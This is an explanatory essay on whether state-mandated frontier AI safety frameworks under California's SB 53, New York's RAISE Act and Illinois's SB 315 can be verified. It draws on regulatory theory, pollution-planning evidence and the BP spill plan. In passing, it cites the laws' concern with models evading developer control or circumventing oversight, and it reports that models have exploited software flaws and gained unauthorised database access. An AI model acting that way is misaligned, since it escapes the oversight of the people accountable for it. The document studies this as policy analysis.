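# What Makes a Mandated Safety Plan Verifiable Rather Than Performative

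## What a mandated safety plan is, and what the AI laws require one to contain

A mandated safety plan is a document, required by law, in which an organisation states how it will find and control the risks it creates. Meat processors, chemical plants and railways have written such plans for decades. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025, has required the largest AI developers to write them since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) follows a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because a company that builds the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

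It can be hard to tell from outside whether a law of this kind is working. Two companies may publish plans of the same length under the same headings, but only one may keep its commitments and take precautions it would otherwise have skipped, while the other's engineers carry on as before. A *verifiable plan* is one whose breach an outsider could detect, with consequences if they do. A *performative plan* satisfies the legal duty to have a plan without changing what the organisation does. The two are not strict opposites, since a company may take great care under a vague plan, and a precise plan may promise only what the company was doing anyway. But if outsiders cannot detect a breach, the public cannot tell whether a company is keeping its commitments or carrying on as before.

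### Three ways to regulate a risk

A lawmaker who wants to make an activity safer can prescribe a method, prescribe a result, or require a plan. Building codes prescribe a method when they require a handrail on a staircase. A builder who fits the rail and passes inspection has complied, even if somebody later falls. Emissions tests prescribe a result, and the manufacturer chooses how to get a car's exhaust below the limit. A fire code may require a school to write its own evacuation plan, with its own exits, meeting points and staff duties, because legislators don't know the building. Rules that make an organisation plan and manage its own risks, without prescribing the methods or the results, are usually called management-based regulation.

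Rules that prescribe methods work when the regulator knows which methods are effective and that knowledge stays good for years. Rules that require results work when officials can measure the result cheaply and early enough to act on it. Catastrophic risk from AI meets neither condition well. Tests and safeguards change from one model to the next, and measuring the result would mean waiting for an event that kills dozens of people. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

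Compliance with a planning rule is harder to check than compliance with a rule that requires a handrail or limits exhaust, because an inspector can see a handrail and a garage can measure exhaust. An inspector can quickly confirm that a plan exists, but may lack the expertise and access needed to confirm that it is sound and that people still follow it when they are busy.

Two other kinds of mandated plan have long track records. An environmental impact statement is a report that US federal agencies must prepare on a major project's expected environmental effects before approving it. A hazard analysis plan (often called HACCP) is a food producer's written plan that names hazards, sets measurable limits at key steps, and specifies what happens when a measurement misses the limit. The categories can overlap, since the food producer writes its own plan but must include numbers in it.

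### Could anyone show that the organisation broke its plan?

Four questions help to tell whether a plan binds the organisation. Could evidence show that the organisation broke it? Who could find that out? What information would they use? What would happen if they found a breach?

Suppose the school's plan commits staff to evacuating pupils promptly and safely. If the last class takes eleven minutes to get out in a chaotic drill, the head teacher can still maintain that this was prompt for a building of that size. No evidence could show a breach, so it hardly matters who is watching. Now suppose the plan commits the school to getting every pupil onto the playing field within four minutes, in a drill each term, and to posting the times on a noticeboard at the gate. Eleven minutes is then a breach, and any parent can read about it on the noticeboard. But parents still depend on the staff member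 with the stopwatch to report the time honestly, and if nobody has the power to act on a breach, the school faces only embarrassment.

The four-minute promise is a *falsifiable commitment*, meaning a promise precise enough that evidence could show the organisation broke it. A verifiable plan needs such commitments, along with the observers, the information and the consequences. But a verifiable plan isn't necessarily a good one, since a school that allowed itself thirty minutes could pass on all four questions and still lose pupils in a fire.

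### Whom California's law covers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines which developers it covers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI system trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

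Only large frontier developers have to write a plan. A small laboratory that trained a very large model would not need one, but it would have to publish a short factual report at each release and tell the state about serious incidents.

Only the company knows both numbers, at least where it is private and does not publish its computing use. SB 53 creates no register of covered developers, so each developer works out for itself whether the law applies. The Legislature evidently saw the difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to consider "external verifiability", meaning whether someone other than the developer could determine who is covered. The act has no similar instruction about verifying the safety plans.

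The plan has to deal only with catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
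- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. A plan may also omit the risk of a model helping with thousands of separate small frauds, because no single incident reaches that threshold.

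### The ten matters in a frontier AI framework

SB 53's name for the plan is a "frontier AI framework", which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
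2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of the decision to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
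6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and deciding when a changed model needs a fresh public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that the company carries out these processes;
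10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The list of required topics is thorough. Its core is the thresholds, mitigations and deployment decision, which have the developer decide in advance what capability would be dangerous, test for it, and act on the result. The large companies had mostly adopted that structure already. The Legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of their reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

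SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with", and conspicuously publish its framework on its website. Because the developer must comply with the framework and not just disclose it, ignoring a published commitment breaks California law, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. Before SB 53, a company that abandoned a voluntary safety policy would mostly have risked bad press.

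How much that duty weighs depends on what the company chose to write.

### A description, with no minimum behind it

Two developers could fill in the parts on thresholds and mitigations very differently. One might write that it evaluates its models for dangerous biological capabilities and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk. The other might write that it will run a particular test before every release, that a score above 20% crosses its threshold, and that it will hold back any model over the threshold until an outside laboratory has spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past the safeguards. Both have described their approach, and both must now comply with what they wrote. But it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the first developer had broken its plan, while the second would be in breach if it released a model over the threshold after only 150 hours of testing.

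SB 53 contains no preference between them. It sets no threshold, names no test and prescribes no safeguard, and it does not require a developer to withhold a model that crosses the developer's own threshold unless the developer's framework promises to. A developer can address several of the ten required matters with very little. The framework must cover "any criteria that trigger updates", but there may be none. It must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, which could arguably be to use them seldom. The matter on deployment decisions uses the word "adequacy", but the developer judges what is adequate. In November 2026, the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) stated that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

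An attorney general could counter that a page of aspirations is not a framework, because the definition requires documented protocols and the penalty clause applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". That reading seems fair and would catch the emptiest plans, though not a plan with real but weak protocols.

A company could be sued for breaking any specific promise in its framework, while a vague sentence carries almost no legal risk. A cautious lawyer reviewing a draft framework under SB 53 therefore has reason to take the numbers out, and a company that leaves them in must have a reason other than this clause of the statute.

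The Legislature knew it was setting no minimum. It wrote in its findings that the act is intended "to create more transparency", while safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". An analysis given to a California Assembly committee called the bill "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 also lost two stricter provisions from an earlier draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions. The published protocol would have had to describe the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", and outside audits would have begun in 2030.

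The thinking behind the final version comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts whom Newsom convened after the veto. Its motto was "trust but verify". Scott Singer and Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, accordingly described the law in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* as a set of "evidence-generating transparency measures". On this view, companies know most about the risks, so the state lets them design their own precautions, collects the evidence, and decides later whether it needs firmer rules. SB 53 provides less for verification than for trust. It gives no official the power to inspect a developer or demand its test results as a matter of routine. Officials rely on what developers send them, on whistleblowers, and on whatever the attorney general can obtain through ordinary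 powers of investigation.

California has limited means of getting more detail from developers without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a longer Carnegie report on how to carry out SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices the state faces at the start of implementation. But the only regulations the act itself provides for would specify which federal incident-reporting rules can stand in for California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version would have let the attorney general make rules, while the final one has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature instead. The state can still issue guidance, which developers may ignore, or bring lawsuits, which are slow.

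### What else the public and the state receive

The framework describes what a developer does in general, while the transparency report covers a particular model. A frontier developer of any size must publish this report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. It may put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

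This report is the closest equivalent in SB 53 to the school noticeboard. A reader can compare it with the framework and look for gaps, such as a promise of outside testing before every release when the report mentions none. But the developer writes both documents, and the reader sees only summaries of the tests. The report may also appear on the day of release, so outsiders can't count on seeing it in time to object. And a developer whose framework promises few assessments can publish a short report with no gaps.

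The transparency report requirement is also limited because it applies only when a developer deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use. A company can therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months without publishing a report. However, large frontier developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" to the office in writing.

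These summaries are confidential. The act exempts them from the state's public records law and tells the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. There are obvious security reasons for this. As a result, only two groups could notice a broken promise about a model in internal use. A handful of state employees see a summary, and the company's own staff see everything and have legal protection if they report a violation. The duty also covers only assessments that exist. The act again leaves it to the framework to describe what an assessment of internal use should include and when the company should make one.

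The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The company may also redact parts of anything it publishes under these provisions where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a precise account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But the precise parts of a plan are also the parts that make it checkable, and a public reader cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary. Under SB 53, the unredacted text stays with the company, and no official routinely sees it.

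### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. In her memorandum on the original, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In bringing New York's law close to California's, the rewrite removed a duty to have reasonable safeguards, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had cited as the original bill's advantage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts from the same template and adds to it.

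All three laws define catastrophic risk the same way, use the same two numbers to determine coverage, and require a plan to address the same ten matters. The table compares their requirements for the plan and its publication.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 (the act itself takes effect a year earlier) |
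| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same, for models in development, deployment or operation in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities | Same as California |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years; the state publishes a list of filers | Disclosure statement every year; the state publishes a list of filers |
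| What the framework does | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten | "describes how" the developer "approaches" the same ten |
| Duty towards the framework | Write, implement, comply with, publish | Same | Same |
| Minimum level of safety | None | None | None |
| Report for each new model | Before or at deployment; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
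| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule; the wording suggests that the state agency must agree |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly; 30 days to publish and justify a material change | Same | Same |
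| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance; developer keeps the original for five years | Same | Same, but the yearly outside auditor sees the unredacted text |
| Power to add detail by regulation | None for frameworks | Yes | None for frameworks |

New York's law introduces the ten matters a framework must cover differently from California's. The law firm Wiley Rein's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the clause as using the same language as California's, which is true only of the ten matters themselves. A New York framework must describe them "in detail", much as the discarded draft of SB 53 would have required, and must describe how the developer "handles" them, which suggests conduct more than outlook. The developer with the proportionate safeguards would have a weaker defense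 in New York than in California, because the state could argue that a single general sentence is not a description in detail and that the document therefore does not comply. The wording affects whether evidence could ever show a breach, but it does not raise the required level of safety, because a developer can describe in great detail a practice of doing very little.

Registration requirements in New York and Illinois help outsiders identify which companies are supposed to have a plan. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the list of companies that have filed will be public. A company could still wrongly decide that it falls below the thresholds, but a competitor or journalist could notice that it is missing from the list.

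Illinois copied California's looser term "approaches" but added ways to check compliance, mainly a yearly independent audit from 2028. It also requires risk summaries to be machine-readable. The stated purpose is to help outsiders verify claims about models, and the format should also make it easier to compare a company's reports over time or with another company's. The framework duty begins in 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so read literally it applies when the act takes effect in 2027. A large developer that releases a model in summer 2027 would then have to summarize assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap probably matters little, because any such company will already have a framework for California.

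New York is the only one of the three where officials can make the plans more demanding without going back to the legislature. The act authorises a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules to implement it and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including one that developers send their frameworks directly to the office. The office could presumably use that power to define "in detail", for example by requiring that a threshold come with the test that measures it, or that a framework state what the company will do when a model crosses one. It is unclear whether the office has the staff to do this. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) in Newsday. It has since opened registration, and large developers have until 1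 January 2027 to sign up, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

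## The view that planning and publication do most of the work

Defenders of California's approach think it is sensible that the law sets no minimum standard, though readers who expect safety law to set standards will see a gap. The defenders argue that having to write a serious plan makes managers look for hazards they would otherwise have ignored, and that publishing the plan lets outsiders and legislators learn from it. In their view, detailed standards can wait until someone knows enough to write good ones.

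### When a firm knows more than its regulator

Most of the theory predates the AI laws by two decades. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, asked when a government should require plans instead of prescribing methods or results. They assumed the government wants to reach a given goal at the lowest total cost, including firms' compliance costs and its own costs of research, monitoring and enforcement.

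Whether officials should require a plan depends largely on how much it costs them to measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely, and on how similar firms are across the industry and over time. Where the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ or keep changing, officials can neither set a good limit nor prescribe a good method, so requiring a plan may be the best option left.

One federal rule on preventing chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. The people who run a plant, unlike an inspector who visits occasionally, know the weak points of its equipment and staff and notice when conditions change. Managers may also think their own rules are more reasonable than the government's and so follow them more willingly.

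*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), summarised a related model. Planning rules are more likely to be the cheaper option when firms vary widely, when the risk is hard to measure, when ordinary rules would require a lot of information from the regulator, and when the size of the risk is uncertain. Frontier AI clearly meets the last three conditions. It meets the first less well, because the state laws cover a small number of very large companies, and a competent agency could get to know each of them. The case for planning rules in AI therefore depends mostly on how fast the technology changes.

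### How a plan that nobody enforces could still change conduct

Firms often don't know which precautions would pay for themselves, and finding out costs money. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will reveal a $1 million saving, and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so if it costs $150,000, the firm won't commission it and will miss any change it would have wanted to make. A law that requires the study reveals such changes, and the firm will then make them without being forced to.

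Their model generalizes this. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, and E(*M*) the gain it expects before planning. The firm learns *M* only after planning. Without a legal requirement, it plans if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. The law has to enforce different things depending on which of these conditions fails.

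| Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Once it has a plan, does the firm gain by carrying it out? | What the law has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; voluntary guidelines may be enough |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness about planning to stop firms hiding what they find |
| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act rests on the idea that firms need a push only to plan. It requires large users of toxic chemicals to trace how those chemicals move through their plants, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it does not require them to carry out the plan. In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

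Massachusetts also keeps the plans confidential. Whatever good they did came from managers having to think about the problem, without any public scrutiny of the plans themselves. That is encouraging for the claim about planning, but it is little evidence for or against the separate claim that publishing plans makes companies safer.

### Whether enforcement discourages ambition

Coglianese explained the reasoning behind laws like the Massachusetts one in *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, a Regulatory Review essay on the Paris climate agreement. Lawmakers want firms to think creatively and aim high, but enforcing the resulting plans "would only punish firms for thinking big and setting stretch goals". For example, a manager who faces a fine for missing a 50% cut in chemical use will promise 10% instead.

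The 2003 article gives a numerical example of the same worry. Suppose the study also has a 10% chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it. Before subtracting the cost of the study, its expected value to the firm falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000. The firm will stop doing such studies if they are voluntary, and if they are mandatory it will have a reason to keep the expensive finding out of the plan.

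SB 53, by contrast, enforces the framework. A developer that falls short of an ambitious promise on outside testing has broken the law, even if it did more testing than a developer that promised none and so broke no law. This is a drawback of enforcement. A developer could reduce it by separating its firm commitments from its aspirations, which the act does not appear to forbid, but it could also label everything difficult an aspiration.

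The strength of the objection depends on whose interests a precaution serves. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect model weights from thieves, so an ambitious security plan may work without the threat of a lawsuit. But a company that holds back a finished model because it has crossed a danger threshold loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. An unenforced promise to hold back such a model is therefore weak. Coglianese and Lazer thought that, in the most common case, firms lack sufficient reason both to plan and to follow through, so their model supports SB 53's duty to comply more than the remark about stretch goals might suggest.

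### Pollution planning in fourteen states

Fourteen US states adopted planning mandates for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether manufacturing plants under a mandate changed more than other plants did. The data covered just over 31,000 plants and came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their releases of listed chemicals.

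The study measured three outcomes: total pounds released, efforts to prevent pollution at its source, and the number of chemicals each plant reported. Plants under a planning mandate had larger falls in pounds released and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source, such as switching to a less toxic input. Although these laws set no strict limits on pollution, states that had them saw a 30% greater decline in certain kinds of toxic pollution than states that didn't, according to Coglianese's essay.

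According to the same essay, the reductions tapered off about six years after a state adopted its law. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash also interviewed managers at firms under the Massachusetts act, who said the effect of planning wore off once they had made the easiest and cheapest changes. For quite a few of them, planning had become largely a paperwork exercise, as sociological critics of mandated plans would expect.

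A defender could reply that the plans had worked, because the cheap improvements stayed in place and there were few left to find. Planning might even suit AI better than chemicals, because a factory can run the same process for decades, while each new model may bring hazards that nobody has yet examined, and perhaps new cheap fixes. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Companies might instead copy last year's assessment into this year's document because the release date is close.

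Comparing changes across plants removes many fixed differences between them, but the states chose whether to adopt a mandate. A state willing to pass a planning law may also have been pressing polluters in other ways. Massachusetts attributed part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999 to its act. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also did better than the national average, even without comparable programmes.

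Reported releases are also flawed evidence. Plants supply the figures themselves, and a total in pounds counts a pound of a mildly toxic chemical the same as a pound of a very dangerous one. Plants also report a chemical only if they handle more than a threshold amount. A plant that falls just below the threshold disappears from the data for that chemical, although it may still release nearly as much as before. According to Stavins and Miller, another paper from their project found that this could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts. Rankings of plants by reported releases could be wrong 45% of the time.

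Some of the distortion behind the 40% figure should cancel out in Bennear's comparison, because plants in states without mandates could also drop below federal reporting thresholds. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the effect Bennear found was not real. Some distortion may remain, because using less of a chemical could also free a Massachusetts plant from the state's planning duty, which gave it an extra reason to get below the threshold. The finding about source reduction is useful here because it doesn't depend on pounds released, although it is also self-reported.

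### What a later study adds

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. It included only plants that had to report every year and chemicals whose reporting threshold had stayed the same, which removes some of the distortion from changes in reporting requirements. State pollution-prevention programmes cut an average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%.

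This supports the idea that government can reduce pollution without ordering reductions, but it does not repeat Bennear's test. Bui and Kapon studied programmes consisting of technical help, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. They did not isolate the effect of having to write a plan, so their smaller number can't simply replace Bennear's 30%.

In their more detailed results, technical help reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional rules did not already cover, so softer measures seem to have added most where there was no firm rule. Fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Improvements also spread from one state to another, mainly between plants in the same industry. If that happens in AI, a published framework could help a competitor that borrows a good precaution from it, even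 if no official reads it.

Bui and Kapon also report that some studies credit the federal release inventory with large improvements, while others find little or no effect. One likely reason is that the Clean Air Act separately regulates chemicals that make up about half of all reported releases by weight, so researchers can easily credit disclosure with reductions that ordinary regulation achieved. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. AI incident reports will be open to the same doubt, because a rising count could mean either more accidents or more honest reporting.

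### Why publication might come first for AI

Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that a fixed barrier works beside a road but that its regulatory equivalent is unrealistic for AI. They prefer a leash, which leaves room to move while someone holds the other end. Coglianese (2023) had already explained in *Regulating Machine Learning* that fixed rules fit badly because what people call an algorithm is often a family of algorithms, combined for a particular purpose, and developers keep replacing the parts.

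*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that there is not yet a rigorous science of evaluating AI models, and that early policy choices tend to persist. A legislature that wrote today's tests into law might therefore be stuck with bad ones. The report recommends policies that generate evidence, starting with areas where the public knows little: how developers acquire data, handle safety and security, and test models before release, and what happens once people use the models.

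The writers count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and experience in other industries as evidence, so they do not propose to wait for a disaster. Besides companies' own publications, they want legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. These reports could show officials where existing law falls short.

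In their November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which public bodies check what companies disclose. They think the danger is already more than theoretical, because models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

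This argument depends on the plans being detailed. If developers publish their tests, their thresholds and how well their safeguards held up, legislators can compare the results and learn which tests the law should require. Legislators would learn almost nothing from vague frameworks. So even someone who wants developers to publish their plans before the law prescribes specific tests has reason to want SB 53 to require more detail than it does.

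In the AEI report of October 2026, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point and sees an advantage in laws that hold developers to safety commitments. Proponents of the stretch-goals argument warn against such enforcement. Supporters of publication agree that detailed rules should wait, but disagree on whether a company should be free to miss its own targets.

The agreement between the California and Carnegie reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar contributed to both. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates, and another contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the state office that receives developers' risk summaries. These connections don't make the argument wrong.

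California has begun moving towards prescriptive rules. On 18 November 2026, less than fourteen months after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). This order, with publication first and standards second, fits the theory. The evidence would be stronger if the standards drew on what was learned from the frameworks. News of AI systems breaking into databases could have prompted the same proposal without any frameworks.

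### When its supporters expect planning to fail

Coglianese and Lazer thought that planning mandates need enforcement. In their model, a firm that lacks its own reasons to act will do so only if the expected penalty is large enough, which requires both a fair chance of detection and a serious consequence. Officials need the data behind a plan and the expertise to judge whether it is sound. Otherwise firms will write plans that minimise their own costs. Officials must also be able to check whether firms follow their plans, or firms may never carry out the expensive parts. California's officials have no routine access to test results, so they are poorly placed to judge the plans or check that firms follow them.

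Even a well-staffed agency can't consistently enforce a rule that asks for "appropriate" procedures, and some inspectors may resolve the ambiguity in the firm's favour. Very precise requirements remove the flexibility that made planning attractive. US food regulators tried a compromise, combining general binding rules with detailed, optional guidance. A processor may depart from the guidance on safety controls, but must then show scientifically that its own method is adequate. California could publish guidance for AI developers, but SB 53 would not put the same burden on a company that ignored it.

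Coglianese and Lazer also think advance approval of plans is more useful when officials can't specify beforehand what a good plan looks like, or when firms may treat planning as a paper exercise. Both conditions seem likely with frontier AI. Their main objection is that officials would have to review thousands of sites, but this hardly applies to an industry with so few large developers. Their theory allows much closer state involvement than California chose.

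The expertise that justifies relying on a firm's plan also creates a harder problem. A firm that understands its processes better than any inspector can find hazards an inspector would miss, and can leave them out of its plan. An AI company might discover in internal testing that a model has a dangerous ability no outsider has thought to look for. If the remedy is expensive, the company has a reason to say nothing, and the state may have no way of knowing there was anything to report. In the Paris essay, Coglianese calls it ironic that the conditions that lead regulators to rely on plans also make it hard to ensure that the plans work. Officials who can't measure a risk or say how to control it will also struggle to notice when a plan omits the worst of it.

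## The view that unchecked plans become paperwork

Sociologists who study organisations describe how work can gradually stop matching a safety plan without anyone intending to deceive. This differs from a company knowingly leaving its worst hazard out of the plan. If the sociologists are right, a law that requires plans but sends nobody to check them against the work will mostly produce documents rather than safer work.

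### How a plan comes apart from the work

Older theories held that organisations have departments, policies and procedures because these coordinate the work. But researchers who studied organisations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt much of their formal structure because lawmakers, courts, professions and the public expect a responsible organisation to have it. Having it brings legitimacy, resources and a defence against charges of negligence, whether or not it helps with the work.

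Plans start to become paperwork because general rules often fit particular jobs badly. Suppose an AI company promises in its framework to repeat its safety tests after every substantial change to a model, and its engineers change the model several times a week. Repeating the tests each time would stall their work, but dropping the promise would look irresponsible. So team leaders decide among themselves which changes count as substantial, and the policy staff who wrote the framework don't ask how. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*, where an organisation keeps the approved structure while its staff work according to practical needs. Managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone, goals stay vague, and data on results are no longer visible.

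The arrangement lasts because people assume their colleagues act in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not regard it as fraud. Staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and trusting them may be the best way to get that effort. But close inspection would expose the inconsistencies, so organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial.

Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where customers can easily judge a product, because an organisation that doesn't coordinate its work will lose those customers. An AI company's customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they can't see whether a precaution prevented a catastrophe, so safety plans seem more exposed to decoupling than plans for product quality.

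### Plans for events nobody knows how to handle

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans that, unlike the engineers' plan in that example, nobody could have followed. His book *Mission Improbable* examines schemes to rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate people after a reactor meltdown, and clean up huge oil spills. The planners had no useful experience of such events, yet their organisations presented the plans as promises they could keep. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) wrote that their purpose was to reassure the various groups an organisation answers to.

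Stricter enforcement does little to improve a plan of this kind, because fining a company doesn't help it do something that nobody knows how to do. A realistic trial, or a rule requiring the company to admit what it has never tried, might at least expose the problem before an emergency.

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power (1999) doubted that auditing, another obvious remedy, would work as well as its supporters hoped. He argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing well beyond the areas it originally covered, and that organisations had reshaped their work so that auditors could check it. Confirming that a manager signed a form is much quicker than finding out whether the precaution on it works, so an organisation can pass its audits while its performance goes largely unexamined. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power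 (2019) added that auditing is not inherently harmful and may be useful, so a good deal depends on what the auditor examines.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped from BP's Macondo well, which lay under 5,000 feet of water. BP had revised its regional spill-response plan less than ten months before the explosion, and the plan claimed that the company could manage a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. The Washington Spectator's *Two Congressmen, One Chair* put that figure at roughly four times the highest estimate of the flow at the time.

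BP could not do what it had promised. It had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which is slow, according to a federal staff report quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a paper by the official inquiry's staff, records that the response eventually involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that their floating barriers, dispersants and skimmers, the same technologies crews had used after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska 21 years earlier, had only a limited effect.

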